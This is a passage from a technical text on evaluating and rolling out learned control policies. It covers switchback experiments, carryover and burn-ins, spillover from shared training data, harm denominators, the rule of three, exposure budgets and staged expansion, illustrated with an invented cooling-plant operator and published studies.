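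Random assignment also allows an exact test of whether the policy has any effect. If it has none, every schedule would have produced the same readings. The analyst keeps the readings fixed, draws thousands of other schedules from the same coin-flipping procedure, and calculates the difference between the two controllers under each. The p-value is the share of those differences that are at least as large as the observed one. Strict alternation rules out this test because the choice of controller for the first day determines the rest of the schedule, leaving only two possible schedules to compare.

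### Carryover that fades but never quite ends

Hu and Wager doubt that carryover stops after a fixed time. In their model, it shrinks in proportion to e<sup>−t/t<sub>mix</sub></sup>, where *t* is the time since the action and *t<sub>mix</sub>* measures how slowly its effect fades. Because carryover never reaches zero in this model, strictly applying Bojinov and colleagues' rule would discard all data after the first switch.

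Carryover can make a good policy look worse than it is. Hu and Wager compare a dispatcher that always sends the nearest driver with one that keeps drivers where demand will soon rise. When the nearest-driver dispatcher takes over from the forward-looking one, it does unusually well for a while because the drivers are already well placed. After the opposite switch, the forward-looking dispatcher starts poorly because the drivers are badly placed.

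A common remedy is a *burn-in*, which leaves out the data just after each switch. Suppose a learned policy truly saves 10% of a building's energy. After each switch, 37% of the gap between the old and new levels of energy use remains after one hour and 14% after two. If the controllers strictly alternate, the measured savings would be:

| Block length | All hours included | Two hours dropped after each switch |
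|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 5.2% | 8.9% |
| 24 hours | 9.2% | 9.9% |

Longer blocks and burn-ins both reduce the error from carryover, but burn-ins can add a different error by excluding certain times of day. If every switch happens at midnight and the burn-in lasts two hours, the analysis never includes data from midnight to 2 a.m. Hu and Wager show that this error is at most Ψ*b*/*l*, where *b* is the burn-in, *l* is the block length and Ψ is the largest difference in the policy's effect between any two times. If the saving varies by up to 6 percentage points over the day, dropping two hours in 24 shifts the estimate by at most half a percentage point.

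Without burn-ins, the error of a standard switchback shrinks no faster than *T*<sup>−1/3</sup> in the worst case, so halving it takes eight times as much data. With suitable burn-ins, halving the error takes slightly more than four times as much data, provided the policy's effect is about the same in the hours dropped for burn-in as in the rest.

Hu and Wager also propose an estimator that covers the whole day and whose error shrinks at nearly the same rate. When a coin flip chooses the same controller again, the start of that block has no carryover from the other controller. The estimator keeps those hours and gives them about twice the usual weight to replace the hours it drops after switches. This works only with random assignment, because strict alternation changes the controller at every block.

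Even a perfect switchback measures the policy's effect only under the conditions of the test, so an estimate from December does not show what the policy would save in July. Hu and Wager's model also excludes effects that build up over time. If a policy wears out a chiller over several months, the chiller is just as worn on the days when the incumbent runs it, so a switchback cannot measure the wear.

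When designers don't know how long carryover lasts, they can use the method in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) to test whether it lasts beyond a given time. If the test rejects "no carryover beyond two hours", carryover lasts longer than two hours. If it doesn't, the experiment may have been too small to detect longer carryover. The paper also tests for anticipation, an effect of future assignments on present outcomes. In the 40 buildings, this could happen if a technician who knew the schedule distrusted the next day's policy and cooled a building in advance.

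Other recent papers study tests that switch several sites or regions between controllers. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) presents a design that had a lower standard error than comparable designs in simulations on e-commerce data, and describes two online experiments that used it. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) redraws the assignments each period to balance the two groups on past outcomes and other known characteristics, which improves precision if these predict later outcomes. One version first groups the units by their previous controller to allow for carryover, but the paper leaves combining long-lasting carryover with spillover between units to future work. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) randomizes the length of each run, so the chance of a switch can depend on how long the current controller has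 been running.

### Lyft's dispatch test

Lyft's learned policy estimates how much a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours, and updates these estimates in real time. It scores each possible match by adding the fare to the expected change in the driver's later earnings at the destination. It therefore favours trips that leave drivers where passengers will soon need them.

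In 2021, Azagirre and colleagues compared the new method with the existing one in a switchback test covering all of Lyft's regions. In a simplified version of the design, they divide the week's 168 hours into consecutive pairs. For each pair in a region, a random draw decides which method runs in the first hour, and the other method runs in the second. The following week, they swap the methods in every hour. Each method therefore runs once in every hour of the week, such as Monday at 8 a.m., which helps because demand follows a weekly pattern. They exclude data from just before and after each switch.

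One-hour blocks were too short. The policy can move drivers only by giving them trips, and most measures took two to three hours to settle after the policy took over. The team concluded that blocks had to be longer than four hours to measure the policy's full effect. With six-hour blocks, a two-week paired test would have only 14 random draws per region instead of 84, so it would have to run much longer to be equally precise.

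DiDi's two-week comparison, described earlier, switched dispatchers every three hours. If its cities took as long to settle after a switch as Lyft's did, they spent much of each block in transition, and the true gain in driver income may have been larger than the company measured.

During Lyft's test, the share of requests for which it could not find a driver fell by 13%. Rider cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year, and launched the policy in all its regions in 2021. The published table gives no margins of error, and all the figures come from a team of mostly Lyft employees. Still, the design avoids the false gain in the taxi example, because at any moment all the drivers and riders in a region used the same method.

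### BCOOLER's daily alternation

Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER against the hand-written rules for about three months at each of their two sites. The controllers alternated daily, so over any two weeks each ran once on every day of the week. Luo and colleagues dropped the two hours of data after each handover and sorted the remaining hours into bins by outdoor temperature and building load (the amount of cooling the building needs). They compared the controllers within each bin, then averaged the differences, weighting each bin by the time spent in it. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

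The bins matter because one policy may run in more hot hours than the other by chance. Suppose the incumbent draws 300 kilowatts in mild hours and 600 in hot ones, while the learned policy draws 270 and 570. Suppose also that 60% of the learned policy's hours are hot, compared with 40% of the incumbent's. The learned policy then averages 450 kilowatts and the incumbent 420, so the learned policy appears to use 7% more. Within the bins, it uses 10% less in mild hours and 5% less in hot ones, an average saving of 7.5%.

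Outdoor temperature is a safe choice for the bins because the controller can't affect it. Load is riskier because the policy can change it. If a policy supplies too little cooling on a hot afternoon, the measured load may fall, and the analysis would compare that hour with hours when the building needed less cooling. A binned comparison of energy therefore needs a separate check that the rooms stayed comfortable.

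Three months contain about 26,000 five-minute decisions at each site, but only about 90 daily assignments. Suppose daily energy use still varied by 10% after the adjustment for weather and load. With 45 independent days for each controller, the 95% interval would be about ±4 percentage points. Both savings would be clearly above zero, but the difference between 9% and 13% could be due to chance.

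Luo and colleagues also found that BCOOLER saved more in cool weather and at low load, perhaps because equipment running near full capacity leaves it fewer choices. They ran their tests as the seasons were changing, so savings might be smaller over a year with a long, hot summer.

### Hours that must stay in the safety count

The operator's safety count includes the two hours after each handover, under its existing rule for excursions near a handover. In a 90-day test across 40 buildings with a handover every day, leaving them out would remove 7,200 hours, or 300 site-days. That would omit about three serious excursions at the incumbent's usual rate, or about nine if handovers tripled the risk.

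Switching may cause some excursions, because two controllers that are safe on their own can work badly when one takes over from the other. The operator marks every excursion near a handover so that the chief engineer can check whether switching caused it. A permanent launch would have fewer handovers, but the people in the building during the test still need protection from these excursions.

Dropping hours from the analysis can also hide energy use. Suppose the learned policy saves 100 kilowatt-hours late in the evening by letting the building warm up, and the incumbent then uses the same amount to cool it again between midnight and two. The analysis counts the saving but not the cooling, because it drops those two hours. After a full launch, the learned policy would have to do that cooling the next morning. The operator can check for this by also comparing total energy use over longer blocks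 with no hours removed.

### Spillover through shared training data

Two controllers can affect each other even in separate cities if both learn from the same data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) describes this problem in recommendation systems. Each version in the test produces data, and the company trains the next model on the pooled data. That model differs from the one the company would get if a single version served everyone, so the test no longer measures the effect of a full launch.

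Suppose the learned policy runs ten of the example operator's 40 buildings, the incumbent runs the other 30, and the policy is retrained daily on data from all of them. Three-quarters of the new data would come from the incumbent's rules, which rarely vary their settings, and a model trained on such data can learn to ignore its actions. After a full launch, all the new data would come from the policy itself, so the test could underestimate how well the policy would eventually perform.

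If two learned policies share data, the test can also hide a difference between them. One might try warmer water on mild mornings and find that it saves energy, and the other would learn this from the shared log without the risk of trying it. The operator might then choose the policy that explores less, which would find fewer such savings once it ran alone.

Brennan and colleagues named this problem "symbiosis bias" in 2025 and confirmed it with data from a test of a large recommendation system, according to Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) in *BAFF*. Oh and colleagues studied it in online advertising, where software chooses an ad and bids for the space to show it. A record enters the log only if the bid wins, so each model's choices and bids determine what the other learns.

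The simplest remedy is to train each model only on its own data. This stops the spillover, but a model trained on half the data may perform worse in the test than it would after launch.

Another option is to keep all the data but give more weight to records that resemble what the model would have produced itself. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* takes this approach. According to Oh and colleagues, it sets the weights using a classifier that estimates whether each record came from the treatment or control group, and the evidence for the method comes only from synthetic simulations.

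Reweighting also has a cost in data. Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot*, measured it at Microsoft with the *effective sample size*,

*n<sub>e</sub>* = (Σ*w<sub>i</sub>*)² / Σ*w<sub>i</sub>*²

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of record *i*. If 1,000 records have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 40, because those ten records supply half of the total weight. Karampatziakis and colleagues found that training a new policy to stay closer to the one that produced the log could increase the effective sample size fivefold without much loss of reward.

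Oh and colleagues propose a compromise between sharing and separating the data. Their filter keeps a record from the other model only if the model being trained would have made a similar choice. One setting limits how low that model may rank the chosen ad, and another limits how much less it may bid. For example, with 30 candidate ads and both settings at 0.5, the model must rank the ad in its top 15 and bid more than half the original amount.

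One simulation compared each trained model's choices with those of a reference model that had served all the traffic alone. The difference score (zero means identical choices) was 6.61 with full data sharing and 0.80 with separate data. The best filter kept only records where both models chose the same ad, and it scored 0.51 while using 22% of the other model's records. Most of the improvement therefore came from ending full sharing, and the filter added a smaller gain.

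The live test is much weaker evidence. It compared the final models for three days, using one advertiser on one ad exchange. Cost per click, in local currency, was 19.58 for the reference model, 9.73 for full sharing and 10.74 for separate data. A filter based only on bids came closest to the reference, at 20.02, and one based on bids and ad choice reached 24.94. But the 95% intervals overlapped heavily, and the interval for the bids and ad choice filter ran from 10.78 to 131.49. The bid-only filter had also done no better than full sharing in the simulation. Oh and colleagues conclude that the best setting depends on the system, but such a small test could also have produced this ranking by chance.

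### The design for the 40 buildings

The invented operator uses one building for one week as its unit. Each Monday at 5 a.m., when the buildings need little cooling, it flips a separate coin for each of 32 buildings to choose that building's controller for the week. It uses separate coins because a heatwave reaches all the buildings at once, and a single coin could put the whole fleet on one controller that week. The 45-week comparison gives 1,440 building-weeks and about 700 handovers. Daily coin flips would give more units but also about 5,000 handovers, each of which could go wrong.

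The other eight buildings never switch. Four keep the incumbent and four keep the learned policy, so the maintenance manager can look for chiller wear that builds up over months. Eight buildings are too few to detect a modest difference, but they might reveal a large one. On average, each controller still runs 20 buildings, as the earlier calculation assumed.

The learned policy retrains only on data recorded while it controls a building. That gives it about 5,760 new records a day instead of the 11,520 it would get after a full launch, so the comparison may slightly underestimate its eventual savings. The hand-written rules do not learn, so the policy's data cannot affect them. When the operator later compares two learned policies, it will keep a separate log for each.

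The operator treats each building-week as one observation, both when calculating energy savings once at the end and when checking comfort every week with a sequential test. If all the buildings respond to the same weather, even the building-weeks are not fully independent, so the operator compares the controllers within each week before averaging over the 45 weeks.

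## Counting and limiting exposure to harm

The weekly coin flips assign each building a controller, but the operator still has to decide how to count the harm that follows. The operator can learn little from twelve complaints about hot rooms without knowing how many people were in those rooms and for how long. *Exposure* is the amount of operation in which harm could occur, and it is the denominator of every harm rate. The operator also has to limit exposure while there is little evidence about the learned policy.

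### Choosing a denominator

Suppose each controller runs for 1,000 site-days and has ten serious excursions, all on hot days. Their excursion rates per site-day are equal. But if the learned policy had 100 hot days and the incumbent had 200, the learned policy was twice as likely to overheat a building on a hot day. If the learned policy's excursions also happened in offices with 500 people and the incumbent's in offices with 50, the learned policy overheated ten times as many people.

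| Denominator | Suits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hours or site-days | Harm that can happen at any time | Quiet nights count as much as hot afternoons |
| Miles | Vehicles, as in Waymo's incident counts | Miles on different roads carry different risks |
| Decisions | Faults in single actions, such as forbidden commands | A policy that decides every minute instead of every five has a fifth of the rate for the same harm |
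| Encounters with a hazard | Risks that depend on rare conditions | The policy may change how often the hazard arises |
| People | Harm to health or comfort | One person may suffer many times |

The invented operator's main rate is excursions per site-day. It also reports excursions per hot day, defined by outdoor temperature, and per person in the building. It chooses all three denominators before the trial, as it does its thresholds.

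The rate of harm looks smaller when the denominator includes people the change never reaches. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, report that 60% of LinkedIn's experiments affected fewer than 10% of active users. If a change reaches 10% of users and makes 5% of those users leave, the loss is only 0.5% of all users.

Bystanders are harder to count because nobody assigns them to a group. In the 40-building trial, they include visitors, night cleaners and the staff of a shop that takes chilled water from the building next door. Before the trial, the operator lists every space that each plant serves. It then records any harm in those spaces, whoever suffers it, and attributes it to the controller assigned to that plant for the week. It divides the number of harms by building-weeks because it doesn't know how many visitors there were. This method still misses harm that spills over to people outside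 the listed spaces or to buildings assigned to the incumbent controller.

### Counting harm by assignment

The fallback controller makes it easy to undercount the harm from a learned policy. Suppose the operator also counts minor excursions, in which the water is above 9°C for two readings in a row. The operator assigns the learned policy 1,000 hours. The policy runs the plant for 900 of them, and the fallback runs it for the hardest 100.

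| Hours | Number | Minor excursions | Rate per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy in control | 900 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Fallback in control after a handover | 100 | 6 | 60 |
| All hours assigned to the learned policy | 1,000 | 8 | 8 |
| All hours assigned to the incumbent | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |

The rate to compare with the incumbent's 5 is 8, because it covers all 1,000 hours that the people in the buildings experience. The learned policy looks more than twice as safe as the incumbent by its own rate of 2.2, but that rate leaves out the hardest hours, which the learned policy handed off. The incumbent had to run its own hardest hours, so its rate includes them.

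A policy can also lower its own rate just by handing over control sooner. If it had handed over another 50 hours, including those with its two excursions, its own rate would have been zero and the assigned rate would still have been 8. A driver-assistance system has the same problem if its developer leaves out crashes that happen just after the driver takes over.

Counting by assignment, which medical researchers call intention-to-treat analysis, doesn't show what caused the six excursions. The policy may have handed over buildings that were already too warm, the switch may have gone wrong, or those hours may have been difficult for any controller. The engineers still need the separate rates to find out. The comparison with the incumbent is fair even if the cause is unknown, because random assignment gives both controllers a similar share of difficult hours.

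Eight excursions are also weak evidence of harm. At the incumbent's rate, 1,000 hours would produce eight or more about 13% of the time. The operator should keep counting but can't claim that the policy has more than halved the rate.

### What zero events can show

If serious excursions are independent and happen at a true rate of λ per site-day, the chance of seeing none in *n* site-days is e<sup>−λn</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

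e<sup>−λn</sup> = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/*n* = 2.996/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

When none of *n* patients has had a complication, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper limit on its probability at 3/*n*. This is almost the same as the exact limit, which is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons keep the rule in mind when a report lists no complications in a sample above 30. For the 16 patients in the Shanghai insulin trial, the rule would give 19% instead of the exact 17%.

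Suppose the learned policy runs in ten buildings for 30 days without a serious excursion. The 95% upper bound on its rate of serious excursions is then 3/300, or one per 100 site-days, which is the incumbent's rate. This rules out a higher rate than the incumbent's at that confidence level, but doesn't show that the learned policy is safer. Lowering the bound to one per 1,000 site-days takes 3,000 site-days without a serious excursion, or 75 days in all 40 buildings.

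The policy would also have to be far safer than that bound to have a good chance of meeting it. If its true rate were one per 1,000, it would have only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 site-days without an excursion. For an 80% chance, its true rate would have to be about one per 13,400. A single excursion raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the operator would need about 4,700 site-days in total.

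Changing the confidence level changes only the numerator of the bound. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the general formula for small early trials, where 95% may not be the right level. At 99%, the bound is 4.6/*n*, or about 1.5 per 100 after the event-free month.

The rule also helps operators choose the size of the next stage. After *n* site-days without an excursion, the rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, so another *m* site-days could bring 3*m*/*n* excursions on average. The next stage can be as long as all the earlier ones combined if the operator can accept an average of three excursions, or a third as long if it can accept only one. After 300 site-days, the next stage could therefore last 300 or 100 site-days, respectively.

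The bound depends on how thoroughly the operator looked for excursions. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask of any report of zero events how thoroughly the researchers searched for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If the operator's sensors catch only half of all excursions, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. If only 20 of the 300 site-days were hot, the risk of an excursion on a hot day could still be 14%. If the policy retrained daily, the bound applies to the retraining procedure and not to the latest version.

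Researchers need a control group when the harm also occurs without the new treatment. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller that planned for 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the upper bound on the rate would have been 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected some liver problems with any painkiller, so they added a control group of similar size. Overheating also occurs under the incumbent, so the invented operator needs the ten-month comparison. The rule of three is more useful for events that the incumbent has never caused, such as a frozen chiller.

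Even then, the upper bound is a poor estimate of the actual rate. After 300 site-days without a frozen chiller, the bound is one per 100 site-days, which would mean 146 frozen chillers a year across the fleet. People who know the plants would not believe that figure, and an operator who used it to calculate costs would cancel every launch. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar problem in medicine. Regulators want companies to use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale, which can make some of these effects look more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious bounds can lead to poor decisions later. It recommends starting from existing knowledge of the risk and using the whole range of plausible rates. For freezing, the operator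 could start from its years of maintenance records, provided the learned policy keeps to setpoints the old rules also used.

### A live trial that reported its breaches

Mateos-Bravo, Laso and colleagues (2026), in *ARGOS*, tested learned policies on a small computing service and counted how often each one broke the limits agreed with users. The service draws maps of where people are moving in Seville, using simulated journeys. Each request states acceptable ranges for the area covered, the share of the data used and the time between updates. The policy adjusts all three as the service's three computers get busier. The researchers trained three kinds of policy with standard reinforcement-learning methods (Q-learning, DQN and PPO). In controlled tests, Q-learning did no better than a fixed setting in the middle of each range, so they took only DQN and PPO into the live test. They froze both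 policies and compared them with the fixed setting.

The live test had 30 trials of 30 minutes each, with 62,976 decision steps for 393 requests. All 21 breaches were of the limit on update times, and all occurred in trials that deliberately overloaded the computers. PPO had 18, DQN had three and the fixed setting had none. Even PPO breached the limit in only 0.12% of its decision steps under overload. Despite its breaches, PPO beat the fixed setting's performance score in all five overloaded comparisons, while DQN did so in three.

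The share of requests affected is less reassuring than the 0.12% figure. PPO handled 81 requests under overload and had 18 breaches. Between about 1% and 22% of requests had a late update, depending on whether the breaches all affected one request or each affected a different one. The published table gives the number of breaches but not the number of requests affected.

Some of the zero counts are also weak evidence about the learned policies. The software keeps every target within the agreed range, whatever the policy chooses, and rejects requests whose required area it can't cover, so a breach of the limits on area or data would be surprising. In the trials without overload, each policy handled 50 requests with no breaches, so by the rule of three the true breach rate could still be as high as 6%.

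The breach count also leaves out users who were stuck in the queue. Under overload, each policy's trials received 180 requests, but only 80 to 82 got far enough to be counted. Mateos-Bravo and colleagues report the queue separately, and it was about the same for PPO, DQN and the fixed setting, so leaving it out probably doesn't distort the comparison. But someone who waits half an hour and gets no map is worse off than someone whose map is a little late, so an operator that wants to know how many people its service failed has to count both.

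### How LinkedIn chose its stages

An *exposure budget* is the most harm, or the most exposure, allowed in a stage of the launch. Software companies have worked out detailed rules for this because they release so many changes. In 2018, LinkedIn was running more than 5,000 experiments a year. An experiment went through four stages on average, each lasting about six days. Teams chose the stages themselves, and in 2015 they used over 300 different sequences.

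Xu and colleagues replaced this with four phases. The team first checks for harm in small stages. It then gives the new version to half of the users for at least a week to measure the effect, because equal groups give the most precise comparison. After that, the team may add larger stages to check that the servers can handle the load, and may keep a few users on the old version for a month or more to look for long-term effects.

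In the early phase, the software calculates the risk of giving the change to a share *q* of users:

R(*q*) = |δ| × *g*(*r*) × *h*(*q*)

Here δ is the relative effect on the people the change reaches, and *r* is the share of traffic it reaches. The functions *g* and *h* raise *r* and *q* to a set minimum if they are below it. Suppose a change halves use of a feature but reaches only 0.1% of traffic, and 1% of users would get it (*q*). Without minimums, the risk would be 0.0005%. With both minimums at a hypothetical 5%, it is 0.125%, or 250 times as high. The minimums prevent a team from treating a terrible change as harmless because it affects few people.

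Every day, a sequential test checks whether the risk is below a tolerance set by the people responsible for the metric. The software then moves to the largest acceptable stage out of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. LinkedIn allowed up to a 20% chance of approving a stage that was too risky, but only a 1% chance of blocking a safe one. If the test was undecided after seven days, the software recommended moving up. This may suit a website that can detect and withdraw a bad change quickly. The operator of a cooling plant should swap the two error rates and wait if the test is undecided.

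Xu and colleagues replayed the method on 484 past experiments. After one day at 5% exposure, it would have increased exposure for 58% of them, and after a week it would have made the same recommendation for all of these. In a replay of all the early stages, 71% of experiments would have reached the half-and-half stage, in a median of 12 days, about half the actual time. The replay shows that the method is fast and consistent, but it does not show how much harm the faster schedule would have caused.

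Xu and colleagues also argue that a small stage can do more harm than a larger, shorter one. If a change cuts revenue by 1%, giving it to 10% of users for two weeks costs 1.4% of a day's revenue (0.1 × 14 × 1%). Giving it to half of users for two days costs 1%. They add that only the short test would detect the loss.

That last claim depends on many of the same people returning to LinkedIn every day, which means that running a test beyond the first week adds little information. If each day brought fresh, independent data, the two weeks at 10% would provide about two and a half times as much information as the two days at 50%. The invented operator would have to check its own data before relying on this claim. It also faces a danger that revenue figures don't show. A test in 20 buildings for two days uses fewer site-days than a test in four buildings for two weeks (40 instead of 56), but a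 software fault would hit 20 buildings at once instead of four.

### Uber's three schedules

Zhao and colleagues compared three ways for Uber to decide when to give a new app feature to more users. In each, a sequential test ran every hour and withdrew the feature if it detected harm.

- A *time-based* schedule fixes the stages in advance, for example 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% on successive days.
- A *power-based* schedule treats only as many users as the test needs to detect a chosen effect. If the feature already appears to be doing more harm than that, it needs fewer users to confirm it.
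- A *risk-based* schedule moves as fast as a limit on the probable loss allows.

The risk-based rule is

Pr(*N*δ ≤ −*C* | data) ≤ *R*

where *N* is the total number of users treated so far and in the next stage, δ is the effect per user, *C* is the tolerable loss and *R* is the permitted chance of losing that much or more. Suppose the company accepts a 10% chance of losing 100 trips. The data so far, combined with what the company believed beforehand, give an estimated effect with mean *m* = 0 and standard deviation *s* = 0.01 trips per user. A bell curve has 10% of its area more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so there is a 10% chance that the feature loses at least 0.0128 trips per user. The limit is therefore

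*N* = *C* / (1.28*s* − *m*) = 100/0.0128 ≈ 7,800

If 3,000 users already have the feature, the next stage can add up to 4,800. If more data halve *s*, the total limit doubles to about 15,600. If instead the mean falls to −0.01, the limit drops to about 4,400.

Two formulas in the paper need correcting before anyone programs them. When *m* is greater than 1.28*s*, the feature looks good enough that the rule sets no limit, but the printed formula gives a next stage of zero. The formula that converts the number of users into a share has its minimum and maximum swapped, so it always returns at least 50%, which Zhao and colleagues meant to be the highest share. Even the version they describe can reduce the share of users only by withdrawing the feature completely, so the number of people treated can keep rising after the budget has run out.

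The tests used synthetic data and data from a real release that had done no harm. In 200 runs on each kind of data, Zhao and colleagues added an artificial harm averaging 5%. In another 200, they added none, to see how quickly a harmless feature reached everyone. The table gives the synthetic result first, then the real-data result. Loss is the number of treated units times the effect.

| Schedule | Average loss, harmful feature | Runs with a loss above *C* | Hours to detect harm | Hours to release a harmless feature |
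|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based, slow | 136 / 135 | 5% / 12% | 63 / 58 | 61 / 67 |
| Time-based, fast | 137 / 141 | 9% / 22% | 55 / 52 | 57 / 63 |
| Power-based | 132 / 124 | 7% / 14% | 57 / 54 | 52 / 60 |
| Risk-based | 136 / 127 | 10.05% / 12% | 52 / 44 | 47 / 52 |

The risk-based schedule was the fastest in both columns of hours, but the power-based schedule had the lowest average loss in both sets of data. With a 10% risk allowance, the risk-based schedule exceeded the tolerable loss in 10.05% of synthetic runs and 12% of real-data runs, because it treats as many people as the limit permits. A company that sets *R* at 10% can therefore expect to exceed its tolerable loss about one time in ten when a feature is harmful, and can choose a lower *R* if that is too often.

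With 200 runs, a share near 10% is uncertain by about four percentage points, so the differences in overruns could be due to chance, except for the fast time-based schedule's 22%. Zhao and colleagues also say the ranking can change with other settings. They suggest that companies start with a time-based schedule because it is simple and transparent.

### One budget for the whole release

Uber's rule allows the same risk at every stage, and these risks can accumulate. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, set one limit for the entire release. Its cost is the total effect on everyone treated,

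*R<sub>T</sub>* = Σ [ *Y<sub>i</sub>*(1) − *Y<sub>i</sub>*(0) ]

where *Y<sub>i</sub>*(1) is person *i*'s outcome with the new version and *Y<sub>i</sub>*(0) is the outcome that person would have had with the old one. Losses are negative, so the budget *B* is a negative number. The release must satisfy

P(*R<sub>T</sub>* > *B*) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is now the permitted chance of exhausting the budget, which Li and colleagues call ruin. They prove that this holds if each stage *t* keeps its own chance of ruin below Δ<sub>t</sub>, and

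1 − (1 − Δ<sub>1</sub>)(1 − Δ<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − Δ<sub>T</sub>) ≤ δ

To keep the total risk to 5% over ten equal stages, each stage can have a risk of about 0.5%. If five stages each had a 10% risk, as Uber's setting would allow, the formula would guarantee only that the total risk stayed below 41%.

The harm can't be measured directly, because nobody sees how a treated person would have fared with the old version, so the method estimates it from the control group and allows for the uncertainty. Before each stage, it calculates the largest number of people it can treat within the limits, up to half of those available. A team can also reserve part of the allowed harm for later stages. In simulations of a feature that began by doing harm and then improved, this led to a faster rollout, because some of the allowance was left when the feature became useful.

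Li and colleagues also compared the method with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, although they had to simulate the individual users' data. LinkedIn's data scientists had set no explicit budget, but their schedule was close to one the method produced with a 1% risk of ruin and most of the budget reserved for the later stages. An operator could use the same comparison to work out how much harm it had implicitly accepted in past launches.

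In 5,000 simulated releases for each of four kinds of data, including some with more extreme values than a bell curve would produce, the method exhausted the budget about 1.2% of the time, against a permitted 5%. It failed in a fifth test, where the effect got worse at every stage. Because the method predicts the next stage from the earlier ones, it kept treating more people than it should have. A learned policy's effect could worsen in this way if each retraining made the policy slightly worse, or if the operator launched it in spring and expanded it into summer.

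The method assumes that everyone assigned to the new version gets it. A learned policy that hands control to its fallback during the hardest hours breaks this assumption. The operator can avoid the problem by defining the new version as the policy together with its fallback, which again means counting by assignment. Li and colleagues also assume there is no spillover, so harm to a bystander does not count against their budget, however serious it is.

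Small counts also make it hard to estimate how much extra harm a policy has caused. Suppose the invented operator sets a budget of five extra serious excursions for the whole launch. After 30 days, the ten buildings assigned to the learned policy have had six excursions and the 30 assigned to the incumbent have had nine. At the incumbent's rate, the ten buildings would have had three, so the learned policy seems to have caused three extra. But that estimate is uncertain by about five either way, as much as the whole budget. The operator therefore sets its budget as a total count, which it can observe, as it already does in its rule that stops the trial at the eighth excursion.

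### Severe and delayed harm

These budgets work best when harm consists of many small losses. Suppose the learned policy has a one in 10,000 chance per site-day of ruining a chiller that costs £200,000. Over 300 site-days, the expected cost is £6,000, which fits easily into a budget of £100,000. But the actual cost will be either nothing or at least £200,000. The stage also meets a rule that allows a 5% chance of exceeding the budget, because the chance of a ruined chiller is 3% and the rule doesn't limit the size of the overrun.

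The operator would probably learn nothing about this risk from the early stages. With no ruined chillers in the data, a method that predicts costs from past averages would predict none. Even over the 6,300 site-days planned for the learned policy in the ten-month comparison, there is a 53% chance that no chiller would be ruined. Once it ran across the whole fleet, the policy would ruin about three chillers every two years. For harm like this, as for freezing, the operator has to rely on fixed limits and cut-out switches. If a single failure could kill someone, the operator should not treat a small first stage as a substitute for these protections.

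When harm is delayed, a launch can expand before anyone knows about the damage. Suppose the operator runs the policy in 4 buildings for two weeks, 10 for the next two weeks, 20 for the two weeks after that, and then all 40. If a harm takes six weeks to appear, the policy will have run for 476 site-days by the time the first case could show up, and the operator will be about to double the number of buildings.

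A count of zero is misleading when the harm can take six weeks to appear. After ten weeks, the policy has run for 1,596 site-days. If no harm has appeared, the rule of three applied to all of them gives an upper bound of 0.19 per 100 site-days. But only 196 of those site-days are more than six weeks old, and using only those gives a bound of 1.5 per 100, eight times as high. The operator therefore leaves out site-days that are too recent for the harm to have appeared, and holds each expansion until enough older ones have accumulated.

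That is practical for a six-week delay but not for chiller wear that takes five years. To check for wear, the operator relies on yearly inspections of the eight buildings that never switch controllers. If chillers wear faster under the learned policy, the operator will find out while those in the other buildings have spent less time under it.

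## Widening the range of states and actions in stages

An exposure budget limits how many buildings a bad policy can affect. The operator also has to limit what the policy may do in each building and under which conditions, then widen those limits as evidence accumulates.

### The order of expansion

The invented operator plans five stages:

| Stage | What the policy may do | What is newly at risk |
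|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Recommend a setpoint every four hours, for the duty engineer to apply or ignore | Little, as long as the engineer checks the advice |
| Small changes | Move the setpoint up to 0.5°C from the incumbent's choice | Small changes that add up over a day |
| Wider setpoints | Choose any setpoint from 5.5°C to 7.0°C | States that are rare in the old logs |
| New equipment or modes | Start and stop chillers, and slow the pumps | Mistakes that last for hours |
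| Harder conditions | Keep control when it is above 28°C outdoors | Mistakes made with no spare cooling |

The early stages keep the policy close to states the operator has data on and limit it to actions that are easy to undo. Setpoint changes come before chiller shutdowns because a setpoint can be restored within minutes, while a stopped chiller can't restart for two hours. Hot weather comes last because the same mistake does the most harm when the chillers are already heavily loaded.

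Unlike shadow mode, the advisory stage shows how the plant responds to the policy's recommendations, because those the engineer accepts are carried out. But the engineer will tend to reject the strangest ones, so this stage provides the least evidence about the policy's most unusual choices. Google followed a similar order when it moved from advising data-centre operators to direct control within a narrow range.

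In the second stage, the software limits the difference between the two controllers:

*a<sub>t</sub>* = *b<sub>t</sub>* + max(−ε, min(ε, π(*s<sub>t</sub>*) − *b<sub>t</sub>*))

Here *b<sub>t</sub>* is the setpoint the incumbent would choose now, and ε is the largest permitted difference. If the incumbent would choose 6.5°C, the policy proposes 7.4°C and ε is 0.5, the plant gets 7.0°C. Poor savings at this stage are weak evidence against the policy, because it may save energy by cooling the building heavily in the morning and only lightly in the afternoon, and the limit restricts both changes.

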